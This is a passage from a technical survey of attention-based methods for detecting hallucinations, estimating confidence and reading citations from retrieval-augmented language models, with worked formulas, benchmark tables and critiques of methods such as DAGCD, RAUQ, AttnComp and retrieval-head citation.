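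This is one of the better tests of reliance on attention features because it uses only questions where adding the context changed the answer. That selection also makes the task easy. In every example, the model found the right words and repeated them, so the classifier learned to recognise successful copying. The labels don't cover words that influenced an answer without appearing in it, or words that the model copied by mistake. For example, the data would not include a case where the model reads about West Germany and answers "Bonn".

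DAGCD then uses the classifier to adjust the next-token probabilities:

adjusted score = P + c · H · U

P is the token's original probability, H is the normalised entropy of the model's next-token distribution, and U is the token's share of the attention on used tokens, with each head weighted by its coefficient. The constant c is 2 for base models and 4 for models trained to follow instructions. Suppose "Bonn" has a probability of 0.35 and "Berlin" 0.25, and only "Berlin" is marked as used, so its U is 1. If H is 0.3 and c is 2, "Berlin" rises to 0.85 and overtakes "Bonn". Only the ten most likely tokens can be raised this way.

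Huang and colleagues had reason to expect this to work, because when a model gave a wrong answer despite having the context, the right token was among its ten most likely choices 66% of the time. Averaged over seven question sets, DAGCD raised exact-match accuracy from 43.1% to 49.9% in Llama-2-7b and from 46.6% to 59.5% in Mistral-7B. The gains were much smaller in the instruction-tuned versions, which are closer to what people use. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.6% in Llama and from 57.0% to 59.0% in Mistral. DAGCD needs only one run, whereas guided decoding with the Lookback Lens has to generate eight candidates.

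### Replications and newer models

Matys and colleagues repeated the Lookback Lens experiment on Llama-2-7b with windows of eight tokens. They ran the original classifiers, retrained them with their own prompts, and compared both with a simpler feature, the sum of each head's attention to the passage alone. They tested each classifier on two datasets, so most cells in the table have two values.

| Detector | Questions to summaries | Summaries to questions |
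|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, original results | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| Lookback Lens, original classifiers | 0.666, 0.635 | 0.506, 0.506 |
| Lookback Lens, retrained | 0.643, 0.681 | 0.523, 0.521 |
| Attention on the passage alone | 0.670, 0.710 | 0.724, 0.660 |

A detector trained on question answering still worked on summaries, but one trained on summaries did little better than chance on question answering. Passage attention gave good results, which suggests that part of the problem is counting the whole prompt as context, since instructions and questions differ between tasks. But the comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the results shown are for the set of heads that did best on the test data.

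They also tried other ways of summarizing attention on the passage, including its entropy. Entropy was the best of four features overall for Llama-2 trained on summaries, but the worst for Llama-3.1-8B trained on questions, so whether concentrated attention is a good sign apparently depends on the model and the task. On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma-2-9B, their preferred feature for each model had transfer AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.85. GPT-4o again provided the labels, but this time its agreement with a human expert was only fair to good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.7 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

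Moving a detector to a different model is harder. Chuang and colleagues had some success moving detectors between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2, using a regression to map one model's heads to the other's. But Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (*LEMON*, 2026) compared Llama-2-7b with Mistral-7B, which has the same number of layers and heads, and found that the lookback values of heads in matching positions were uncorrelated (r = 0.04). They then took six models from the Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families and tested each one with detectors trained on the other five.

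On average, the Lookback Lens reached an AUROC of 0.515 on the unseen model, or 0.571 after a procedure that matched up similar heads. Using only the probability of each generated token did better, at 0.598. LEMON, a network whose output doesn't depend on how a model orders the heads within a layer, reached 0.694 with the token probabilities as an additional input and 0.656 without them. Attention maps therefore contain signs of unsupported text that different models share, but a list of heads from one model is of little use for finding those signs in another.

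*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) still uses lookback ratios, but with a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. It keeps only the heads that best separate the two classes and combines their ratios with other signals. *InterpDetect* (2025) similarly reuses ReDeEP's two scores, computing them for chunks of text and giving them to a classifier.

Other internal signals have worked better than attention on some tests. The detector of Xiong and colleagues uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden vector as a small number of active features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. A classifier trained on the features most closely related to hallucination reached an AUROC of 0.841 on RAGTruth with Llama-2-7b and 0.896 with the 13B version, compared with 0.746 and 0.824 for ReDeEP.

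Long documents are a problem for all these detectors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRIVIA+, a benchmark with human labels and contexts of up to 94,000 characters. ReDeEP's F1 score fell from 0.630 on RAGTruth to 0.535 on TRIVIA+ with Llama-2-7b, and from 0.612 to 0.531 with the 13B version. About 35% of the responses in TRIVIA+ contain hallucinations, so a detector that flagged every response would score 0.52. ReDeEP also couldn't process 14% to 22% of the responses because their contexts were too long. Part of the drop may have occurred because other models wrote the responses in TRIVIA+, so Llama-2's attention showed how it read them rather than how they were generated.

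In the same study, a separate language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged each response and scored an F1 of 0.694 on TRIVIA+ and 0.617 on RAGTruth. Its score also fell to 0.621 on contexts above 5,000 characters. That model dates from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. *RAGognizer* (2026) reports that smaller detectors that read only the text, including LettuceDetect, do well on the type of data they trained on and worse on other types.

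Attention-based detectors are still faster than a separate judge, which has to read the documents and the response again. LEMON adds less than 8% overhead to text generation and can stop an answer partway through. But these detectors need the attention weights, which companies that offer a model only as an online service don't usually provide. Even with an open model, the fast attention software that most systems run never stores the full set of attention weights, so the operator has to switch to a slower method to get them.

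## Reading confidence from attention

The detectors in the last section look for text that the documents don't support. Other researchers want to use attention more broadly, to score how likely an answer is to be right. They usually call this score confidence, although it often isn't the probability that the model assigns to its answer.

### Attention on the instruction

*AttnComp* produces such a score as a by-product of filtering documents. Its prompt has a fixed instruction, then the documents, then the question. The first 13 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct process this prompt, and an added attention layer, built from 16 heads of the model's fourteenth layer, compares the question with the rest. The question's tokens can attend only to the instruction and the documents in this layer, so the scores s of these segments sum to 1:

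confidence = 1 − s(instruction) = Σ s(document)

The filter takes documents in order of score until the total, including the instruction's score, reaches 0.95. If the instruction alone scores 0.96, the filter keeps no documents. A document's attention share can't reveal such a retrieval failure.

Without training, the layer gave some documents high weights even when all of them were irrelevant. The researchers therefore trained it on 8,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with 100 documents. For 2,000 of them, no document was relevant. Training pushed the instruction's score towards 1 for those questions and towards 0 for the rest.

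The researchers labelled the documents automatically. They ran the untrained filter on each set in three different orders, and labelled the documents it kept every time as relevant if Llama could answer correctly from them. If Llama failed with these documents and also with all 100, they assumed that none was relevant, replaced the selected documents with random ones, and labelled the whole set irrelevant.

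Across five sets of questions, the filter raised average accuracy from 42.3% with all 100 documents to 44.2%, while cutting the text to about a seventeenth of its length.

The researchers tested the confidence score only on HotpotQA and graded answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The average F1 was 0.13 for questions with a confidence below 0.1 and 0.91 for those above 0.9. But the correlation between confidence and F1 over individual questions was only 0.35. If the ten confidence bins had held equal numbers of questions and F1 had risen steadily from 0.13 to 0.91, the correlation would have been at least about 0.5. The two extreme bins therefore probably contain relatively few questions, and the score is less informative for a typical question. The researchers didn't compare it with other measures, such as the probability of the answer.

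The score measures the quality of the retrieved documents, not the generator's certainty. The added layer finishes before the generator writes anything, so the score can't depend on the answer. The score also correlated with F1 almost as well (0.32) when the generator was given all 100 documents instead of the filtered ones. In another experiment, a Qwen model wrote the answers from documents filtered in the same way. A question would get the same score with either generator, even if only one of them could answer it.

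Llama answered 23.6% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without any documents. On these questions, the generator could be nearly certain, and right, while the confidence score was close to zero. The score can also be high when the answer is wrong, if retrieval finds a good passage and the generator misreads it. *AttnComp* acknowledges that its score covers only retrieval and may be inaccurate when other factors matter.

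The labels make this distinction slightly less clear. A question could end up in the "no relevant document" group because Llama couldn't use a good document, so the score may also reflect how hard a question is for Llama.

### Attention on the preceding token

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, found a signal of errors in attention to the preceding token rather than to documents. In a few heads, each new token normally puts a high weight on the token just before it, and this weight drops when the model writes something wrong. When asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, Llama-3.1-8B answered with a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger. In one head of layer 29, the weight on the preceding token fell sharply at "falcon". Averaging over all heads in the layer largely hid the difference between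 right and wrong answers, and attention to tokens more than two places back showed almost no difference.

Their method, RAUQ, picks the head in each layer with the highest average weight on the preceding token. It then combines that weight, a, with the probability P of the current token and the confidence c of the previous one:

cᵢ = α · Pᵢ + (1 − α) · aᵢ · cᵢ₋₁

The first token's confidence is its probability, and α is 0.2 for base models. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 and the previous confidence was 0.5. With an attention weight of 0.6, the new confidence is 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42. If the weight drops to 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.22, even though the token's probability is still 0.9. RAUQ averages −ln c over the answer in each middle layer and uses the highest average as the uncertainty.

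To test RAUQ, Vazhentsev and colleagues discarded up to half of the answers, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how much the quality of the rest improved. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) puts this improvement on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. The table compares RAUQ with the probability of the whole answer and with the average log-probability per token. The twelve datasets cover question answering, summaries and translation. CoQA is the closest to retrieval, because it is the only one where the model answers questions about a passage in its prompt.

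| Model | All twelve: whole answer | All twelve: per token | All twelve: RAUQ | CoQA: whole answer | CoQA: per token | CoQA: RAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.342 | 0.370 | 0.413 | 0.262 | 0.259 | 0.265 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.291 | 0.331 | 0.335 | 0.291 | 0.270 | 0.252 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.357 | 0.385 | 0.422 | 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.331 |
| Falcon-3-10B | 0.301 | 0.326 | 0.351 | 0.300 | 0.276 | 0.292 |

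On average, RAUQ beat per-token probability by 0.004 to 0.043, while adding less than 1% to the running time. Its AUROC was 0.716, against 0.710 for per-token probability. It had no consistent advantage on CoQA, so these results give little evidence that it helps when the answer is in a supplied text.

The attention weight helps. When Vazhentsev and colleagues removed only that weight from the formula, the average PRR of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.413 to 0.330. For instruction-tuned models, they replaced the token probability with a measure based on the entropy of the next-token distribution and set α to 0.9, which gives attention a much smaller role. The average PRR was then 0.379, compared with 0.365 for token entropy alone.

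Because RAUQ needs no labelled examples, it also performs better on new tasks than trained detectors. On ten datasets, a classifier using lookback ratios had an average PRR of 0.495 when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.166 when it was trained on the others. RAUQ scored 0.432.

Low uncertainty is weak evidence that an answer is right. Vazhentsev and colleagues read the 20 most and 20 least uncertain answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They found that 95% of the most uncertain answers were wrong, but so were half of the least uncertain ones. Most of the wrong answers in the least uncertain group repeated common misbeliefs, which a model can produce with great confidence.

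### Attention on the input

In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) adapted RAUQ by replacing the weight on the preceding token with the average weight on the input. They reasoned that a model that attends little to its input is probably answering from memory. They compared this and other variants with semantic entropy, which samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups.

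Across six models, the best method depended on the type of error. Semantic entropy did best when the model lacked the knowledge, as in questions about things that don't exist, because the model's answers varied from sample to sample. The attention variants did best when the passage contradicted itself or known facts, or didn't contain the answer. In those cases the model tended to repeat the same wrong answer. For Qwen-2.5-7B with self-contradictory passages, the AUROC was 0.722 for the input variant, 0.709 for the original RAUQ, 0.504 for per-token probability and 0.469 for semantic entropy.

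Attention to the input, however, probably doesn't explain the 0.722. A head's weights sum to 1, so their average over an input of 500 tokens can't exceed 0.002. With an average that small, the attention term in the formula almost disappears, and each token's confidence is close to α times its probability. Hajji and colleagues note that averaging over the input and averaging over all earlier tokens gave nearly identical results because the weights were so low.

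The score should then rank answers much as per-token probability does, yet it did far better. Answer length may partly explain this. If the first token keeps its full probability, as in the original RAUQ, the factor α applies only to the later tokens. With α at 0.2, this adds 0.80 to the uncertainty of a two-token answer and 1.53 for a twenty-token answer. Such a score would detect errors well on any dataset where wrong answers tend to be longer. Hajji and colleagues also chose α to maximise the AUROC on the same benchmarks they report, which favours all the variants.

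### Does spread-out weight signal an error?

None of these scores uses the entropy of attention over documents, although it is a natural candidate. Entropy might be lower when a model has found its answer, because its attention would concentrate on one passage instead of spreading over all of them.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *DioR*, which describes a system that decides whether to search for documents at all. One of its signals is "attribution entropy", which measures how evenly the model's focus is spread over the words of the question. They argue that a model focuses on a few keywords when it can answer correctly and spreads its focus evenly when it is about to hallucinate. But they calculate these weights before any retrieval, using integrated gradients rather than attention, so the result doesn't show whether an even spread of attention over documents is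 a bad sign.

The paper proves only that entropy is high when the weights are even and low when they are concentrated, which is true of any distribution. The link to hallucination is a separate empirical claim. Guo and colleagues base a classifier on it, trained on questions that Llama-2-7b answered correctly or incorrectly. By their description, the classifier also receives the correct answer as an input during training, which it wouldn't have in use.

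Removing this early check from the full system lowered its scores on four sets of questions by 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points. Each set had about 1,000 questions, so that is seven to ten answers per set. Removing a second detector, which looks for errors during generation, lowered scores by up to 5.1 points.

*AttnComp* also gives evidence that spread-out attention can be appropriate. It compared questions that one sentence or paragraph can answer with questions that need material from several places, using documents of similar length. On average, it took the 39 sentences with the most attention to reach 80% of the weight for the first kind of question, and 63 for the second. A threshold on entropy would flag the second kind even when the model was using exactly the right passages.

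Length is a further problem. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *BEE-RAG*, derive how the entropy of attention over tokens grows with the length n of the context. If the scores that enter the softmax are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the entropy is approximately

H ≈ ln n − 0.5

Increasing the context from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens raises the attention entropy by ln 4, or 1.39 nats, with no change in how the model scores individual tokens. Real attention scores aren't independent, so this is only a rough estimate of the effect.

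The same happens with documents, and dividing by the maximum entropy doesn't fully correct for it. Suppose the relevant document always gets eight times as much weight as each irrelevant one. The table shows how its share and the entropy change.

| Documents | Share of the relevant document | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 2.68 | 0.89 |

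The model separates the relevant document from the others equally well in both rows, but a fixed cutoff of 0.8 on the normalised entropy would accept the prompt with five documents and reject the one with twenty. Each number of documents would need its own cutoff.

Wang and colleagues treat rising entropy as a fault to correct and do not test whether it signals error. Their method adds a bias to each document's attention scores, based on the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the passage supports an answer. The biases vary more as the context gets longer, which keeps the entropy roughly stable. Without training, this raised Qwen-2.5-7B's average exact-match accuracy on four question sets from 28.65% to 31.42%. When the biases came from a separate reranking model, accuracy was only 28.87%, so which documents receive the weight seems to matter more than how concentrated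 it is.

The direct evidence gives little support to a general rule that spread-out weight means an error. Matys and colleagues' results with entropy differed from one model to another, and the document posterior in the original RAG model tends to be flat for tokens the model predicts confidently.

### Confidence without attention

Search scores alone can also indicate the quality of retrieval. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) use them with conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from labelled examples with a guaranteed error rate. They took questions with known sources and found the search score that 90% of the correct passages exceeded. For a new question, the system keeps only the passages that score above this threshold.

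If new questions resemble the labelled ones, a correct passage has about a 90% chance of being kept. The paper also states this guarantee as the chance that a passage above the threshold is correct, but that doesn't follow. If 100 passages are correct and 900 are not, a threshold could keep 90 of the correct ones and 600 of the others. It would meet the guarantee, but only 13% of the passages it kept would be correct.

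The guarantee also depends on the retriever finding the right passages. Geissler and colleagues checked how often at least one of the ten retrieved passages passed the threshold. On ten of 13 datasets, this happened for 89% to 98% of questions, close to the 90% they expected. On two financial datasets, the rates were only 76% and 61%, and filtering lowered the share of answers judged correct by about 10 and 16 percentage points. On a set of expert questions, filtering raised that share from 53.0% to 59.5%.

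For the answer itself, Geissler and colleagues return to attention, using a classifier on lookback ratios computed for each passage. It reached an AUROC of up to 0.77. A version that also counted attention to the system prompt and the question reached 0.82, but they advise against it because they suspect it learns which kinds of questions tend to go wrong, such as financial ones, rather than whether the answer matches the passages.

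Sampling several answers is the main alternative for measuring the generator's own uncertainty. One such method, semantic density, compares an answer's meaning with the meanings of other sampled answers. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' experiments, it had the best PRR on CoQA for all four models, between 0.350 and 0.401, while RAUQ's was between 0.252 and 0.331. But sampling made each answer take more than five times as long.

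### Ranking is not calibration

Most of these tests measure only whether a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave both unchanged. Calibration is stricter because it depends on the scores' actual values.

Vazhentsev et al. and Hajji et al. tested their attention scores only for ranking, and Vazhentsev et al. leave calibration to future work. RAUQ's confidence c also can't be read as a probability, because the formula can lower it even when the model gives every token a probability of 1. If the attention weight is always 0.5, for example, c starts at 1, falls to 0.6 at the second token and settles at 0.33.

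Geissler and colleagues' classifier outputs a probability, but they evaluate it by AUROC. They also trained it with equal total weight on correct and incorrect answers, which tends to distort the probabilities if one kind of answer is more common.

*AttnComp* comes closest to a calibration test, since it reports the average F1 at different levels of confidence. The averages at the lowest and highest levels, 0.13 and 0.91, look about right for a calibrated score. But F1 gives partial credit, so it isn't the fraction of answers that are right, and the paper doesn't report calibration error.

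Even a well-calibrated score of this kind would be calibrated only for a particular rate of retrieval failure. A quarter of *AttnComp*'s training questions had no relevant document. If the score were perfectly calibrated for that mixture, a confidence of 0.5 would mean a 50% chance that some document was relevant. In a system where retrieval fails for only 5% of questions, the same score would mean a chance of about 86%. The ranking of the questions would stay the same, so AUROC would not reveal the error.

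## Turning one head's attention into citations

The scores in the last section apply to a whole answer, but a citation has to link one statement to the source sentence that supports it. Attention averaged over a thousand heads is usually too spread out to identify that sentence, so several recent methods derive citations from one head, or a few, whose attention tends to fall on the relevant passage.

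### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) named such heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. In their needle-in-a-haystack tests, they hid a short sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asked the model a question that only the needle answered. According to one needle, nothing in San Francisco beats having a sandwich in Dolores Park when the sun is out.

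A head counts as copying a token if its highest weight falls on that token in the needle just as the model writes the same token. The head's retrieval score is

retrieval score = needle tokens copied / tokens in the needle

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths and ten positions in the text. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, their threshold for a retrieval head, and 45% to 73% scored zero.

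Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads had much less effect. A model might recall the sandwich but leave out the park when only the strongest heads were masked, and it invented an answer, such as going to the beach, when more of them were. Masking also lowered F1 on questions about recent news articles, by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another. Masking made little difference when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

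This is good causal evidence that models need these heads to copy from a long text, but it doesn't show that the sentence a head attends to is the source of the words being written. Wu and colleagues chose needles that the models couldn't have learned in training, so the models could answer only by copying. With ordinary retrieved documents, a model may be able to answer from what it learned in training.

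Using a single fixed head is also a simplification, because different heads copy at different tokens. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, recorded which heads were copying at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads were active at each token, but 238 were active at least once. They also compared the active heads with the 20 that had the highest average scores, dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. This overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across five models.

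Those figures look low partly because the sets differ in size. With 13 active heads and 20 fixed ones, Llama-3.1-8B's overlap of 0.35 means roughly eight or nine of the 13 were in the fixed set. Masking the active heads still damaged recall far more than masking the same number of fixed heads, but the active heads had an advantage in this comparison because the procedure picked them after a first run had shown which token the model would write.

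Lin and colleagues also used heads to choose which parts of a prompt a model could see while answering HotpotQA questions. Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 0.559 with five heads predicted again at each step, compared with 0.510 with five fixed heads. The fixed heads did better in Llama-3.2-3B, and the difference was under 0.02 in the other three models. A fixed head therefore probably misses some tokens, but this matters less for a citation that covers a whole clause.

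### Choosing a head by meaning

*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, takes citations from one head's attention. It uses a "semantic probe" to choose the head, because a retrieval score counts only exact copying and answers often paraphrase or condense their sources.

The probe uses 200 questions about long documents, half in English and half in Chinese. The model answers each one, and a separate encoder finds the source sentence closest in meaning to each clause of the answer. A clause counts as supported if its cosine similarity to that sentence is at least 0.70 and as unsupported if it is 0.65 or less. The probe ignores clauses in between.

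For a supported clause, a head's score rises by the fraction of tokens at which its highest weight falls in the matching sentence. For an unsupported clause, the score falls by the largest fraction for any one sentence. Suppose a head's highest weight falls in the matching sentence at eight of a supported clause's ten tokens. For an unsupported clause of ten tokens, the largest number for any one sentence is three. The head then scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. With more clauses, the probe averages the gains and losses separately, giving more weight to the clearest matches and mismatches. The head with the highest average score becomes the citation head.

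The probe therefore selects a head that points to sentences resembling the answer. It never tests whether changing those sentences would change the answer.

### From weights to a citation

The model then answers new questions without any instruction to cite. For each clause of the answer, the method averages the citation head's attention over the clause's tokens and divides by the total on the document, so that the weights sum to 1. It then adds the weights within each source sentence, because averaging would lower the score of a long sentence that is only partly relevant.

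The result is a row of shares, one for each of the M source sentences. The decision to cite depends on the largest share and the entropy H of the row:

score = largest share − H / ln M

If the score exceeds −0.7, the method cites every sentence whose share is more than half the largest. Otherwise it cites nothing. Three rows over six sentences show how this works:

| Shares of the six sentences | Largest share | Normalised entropy | Score | Sentences cited |
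|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.10, and 0.05 four times | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.20 five times, and 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.698 | 5 |
| 1/6 six times | 0.17 | 1.00 | −0.83 | 0 |

The rule was designed for cases like the first row. The second row barely passes, even though its attention is spread evenly over all but one of the sentences. In a document of 400 sentences, an even split over 70 of them would score about −0.69, and the method would cite all 70. Real attention is rarely this even, but the threshold clearly rejects only very diffuse rows.

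Dividing by the total attention on the document also removes a sign that the answer may be invented. Wu and colleagues found that when models invented answers in the needle tests, the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt. The shares don't reflect this, so the method may still cite a sentence for an invented answer.

### Results on LongBench-Cite

The paper tests the method on LongBench-Cite, a set of 1,000 questions and summarization tasks in English and Chinese. GPT-4o judges the citations. A statement with citations gets a recall of 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on whether its cited sentences, read together, support it fully, partly or not at all. A statement without citations gets 1 if it needs none, as with an introductory remark, and 0 otherwise. Precision is the fraction of citations that support at least part of their statement.

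The table gives F1 scores for three ways of citing. In the first, the model writes citation markers as part of its answer. In the second, the encoder from the probe matches finished clauses to source sentences by meaning. LongCite-8B is Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 45,000 examples to write citations.

| Model | Written by the model | Matched by meaning | Read from one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | 65.8 | 82.7 |
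| Qwen3-8B | 56.9 | 67.5 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| LongCite-8B | 72.0 | not tested | 86.4 |

GPT-4o scored 65.6 when prompted to write its own citations. For LongCite-8B, the paper reused the head identified in Llama-3.1-8B, because Wu and colleagues had found that fine-tuning a model changes retrieval scores little.

The published average of 72.0 for LongCite-8B's own citations weights five groups of questions equally, while the attention method's 86.4 weights each group by its size. Weighted by size, LongCite-8B's citations score 74.0, so the attention method leads by about 12 points instead of 14. For the other models, the fairest comparison is with matching by meaning, because both methods add citations to the same answers. The attention method leads that comparison by 15 to 18 points. Both methods use thresholds chosen on 50 examples from the benchmark itself,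 but with so few settings to tune, this probably had little effect.

For Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the entropy rule with a simple threshold of 0.15 on a sentence's share lowered F1 from 82.7 to 78.9. *Reading Citations from Attention* attributes the drop to false citations on clauses that need none. But precision rose slightly, from 86.4% to 87.6%, while recall fell from 81.4% to 74.8%, which suggests too few citations rather than too many. If a clause draws equally on eight sentences out of 400, each sentence has a share of 0.125, which fails the simple threshold, but a score of −0.22 under the entropy rule, which passes easily. The entropy rule may therefore help mainly by allowing citations when the evidence is spread out.

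Averaging the sentence weights instead of adding them lowered F1 to 77.4. Using more heads also made the citations worse, with F1 falling steadily across the averages of the top three, five and ten heads, to 81.2 with ten.

Attention also worked well for citation in a medical setting. In *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), citations read from Qwen3-8B's attention reached an F1 of 92.2 on summaries of radiology reports and 88.5 on summaries of dialogues. Matching by meaning was close to random on these summaries, so it was a much weaker baseline than on LongBench-Cite.

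In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) found a less consistent advantage. They used questions with known evidence among about 20 documents and counted only those the model answered correctly, so a wrong answer couldn't count as a failure to cite. They tested attention from all heads, from selected heads, and from heads with learned weights. With Qwen3-8B, none of these beat the model's own citations on average, but combining them with those citations improved the result by 5 points.

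Attention did worse when the evidence didn't contain the words of the answer. One example asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another gives the date of a coup there. For such questions, attention was best at finding the document that contains the answer, while a search model that also received the question was better at finding the documents for the earlier steps.

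Attention beat the search models on longer answers about scientific papers and government reports. This may help explain the high scores on LongBench-Cite, where the prompt asks for a detailed answer. A full sentence that repeats the names in the question gives the head more tokens to use in finding each piece of evidence.

### The claim of faithfulness

*Reading Citations from Attention* has "Faithful Source Attribution" in its subtitle and describes the citations as a trace of the evidence the model used. But GPT-4o judged only whether the cited sentences support the text. None of the experiments removes or alters a source to see whether the answer changes, so the results aren't evidence that the model relied on the sentences it cited. The paper doesn't discuss this gap. Its limitations section is about merging fine-tuned models and seems to belong to a different paper.

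In one of its examples, LongCite-8B was asked when the arena that hosted the 2003 National Hockey League All-Star Game was completed. It answered that the game took place at the Office Depot Center, which was completed in 1998. The model cited a sentence describing the arena, while the attention method cited a sentence placing the game there. The paper presents the second citation as a correction, but neither sentence gives the year 1998, which is the answer to the question. The model may have taken the year from another sentence or from memory, and the attention map isn't enough to determine which.

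An earlier experiment gives a more direct reason for doubt. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) also read citations from one head, with a method called AttnAttrib. To find the parts of the model that matter when it answers from a passage, they replaced each part's output with its output on a corrupted prompt. About ten heads accounted for most of the effect. They chose the one whose attention over the passage had the lowest entropy, and its attention pointed to the answer.

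They then edited passages so that the models would answer from memory. For example, they replaced "Seattle" with a dash in a passage about where the Space Needle is. The head still attended strongly to the altered spot. A citation based on that attention would name the passage as the source, even though the passage no longer contained the answer and the model had answered from memory.

Attention to that spot could still affect the answer. When Basu and colleagues increased it in the layers most important for copying, 92% of the answers switched to the text in the passage. The original weight was high enough to make the passage look like a source on an attention map, but too low to determine the output. So even a head chosen by causal tests can attend to a passage that didn't decide the answer.

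### Adding sentence structure

*Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of attention maps. A model writes from left to right, so its attention at one word can't reflect the words that follow. Suppose it writes that a company "earned one million dollars and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013, respectively". At the word "one", the model hasn't yet written the year the figure belongs to, so the right document is harder to identify from attention at that word.

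The method averages the attention of all heads in one layer near the middle of the model. For each word of the answer, it keeps the two prompt tokens with the highest weights. It then uses a dependency parse, an analysis of which words in a sentence depend on which others, to find the other words in the same fact. Starting from "one", it goes up to the verb "earned" and collects the words that depend on that verb, including "company" and "2012". It leaves out "two million dollars" and "2013", which belong to the other fact. It then combines the evidence for all the collected words and uses that as the evidence for "one".

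The table shows how often the method chose the passage or sentence that human annotators had marked as the source.

| Model and dataset | Attention alone | With sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, QuoteSum | 79.4% | 93.3% |
| Llama-2-7b, QuoteSum | 81.3% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2-7B, VERI-GRAN | 70.9% | 84.6% |
| Llama-2-7b, VERI-GRAN | 66.7% | 78.2% |

Combining the evidence this way worked better than extending it to the whole sentence, probably because a sentence can contain more than one fact.

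Ding and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on the cited passages, which the anonymous submission did not. They had the models write new answers, removed the passage that their method had chosen for each span of text, and measured the drop in the span's log-probability. For Qwen2's answers on QuoteSum, the average drop was 4.08 nats when the method used attention alone and 6.17 when it also used sentence structure. Removing a random passage gave a drop of 0.81, and removing the most influential passage, found by trying them all, gave 6.41. The method therefore usually found a passage that the model needed. But the test covered only words that an earlier step had identified as sensitive to the context, so it doesn't show what the method would do with text written from memory.

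The method worked just as well when the attention came from a different model. Llama-2's attention, computed while it processed Qwen2's answers, picked out passages whose removal lowered the log-probability by 6.18 nats, compared with 6.17 for Qwen2's own attention. This is useful when the original model's weights are unavailable. The result also weakens the idea that attention gives good citations because it records how the model wrote its answer. Llama-2 did not write these answers, so its attention could only show which passages matched them. On these datasets, where answers mostly repeat the wording of their sources, a good match is apparently enough to predict which passage Qwen2 needed.

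### Documents with images

*MULTATTNATTRIB* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to long documents with both text and images. Copying can't identify the right heads for images, because a model doesn't reproduce pieces of an image in its answer. The method instead replaces the evidence with text or an image of the same size from another document and measures how much each head's attention to that position falls. A head that attends to the position regardless of its content shows no drop. The method also lowers the scores of heads with high entropy, then averages the attention of the best eight. It needs 90 labelled examples to choose the heads and set its thresholds.

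The table gives F1 on 608 questions for Qwen3-VL-30B. "Prompting" means giving the same model the whole document, including its images, and asking it to name its evidence. "Simple selection" chooses heads by how strongly they attend to the evidence, without replacing anything. MAVIS is another method that prompts the model for citations.

| Evidence | Prompting | MAVIS | Simple selection | Selection by replacement |
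|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.485 | 0.764 | 0.595 | 0.596 |
| Images | 0.617 | 0.601 | 0.712 | 0.776 |
| Both | 0.493 | 0.544 | 0.521 | 0.582 |

Selection by replacement made almost no difference for text, where MAVIS was clearly better. It helped with images, perhaps because attention to an image depends more on where the image is in the prompt. The best heads for images were also in deeper layers than many of the best heads for text, so a head chosen on text alone may work poorly for images.

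Replacing the evidence makes the choice of heads more reliable, but the method measures the change in attention, not in the answer. The model is also given a finished answer and finds evidence for it, whether or not it wrote that answer. Tran and colleagues therefore describe their citations as signals for locating evidence, and say that these don't fully explain how a model produces its answers.

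## Testing attention against the removal of documents

Ding and colleagues checked their citations by removing passages, and anyone can apply the same test to an attention map. The simplest version of the test is leave-one-out, which *AttriBoT* (2024) writes as

score(s) = ln p(answer | all sources) − ln p(answer | all sources except s)

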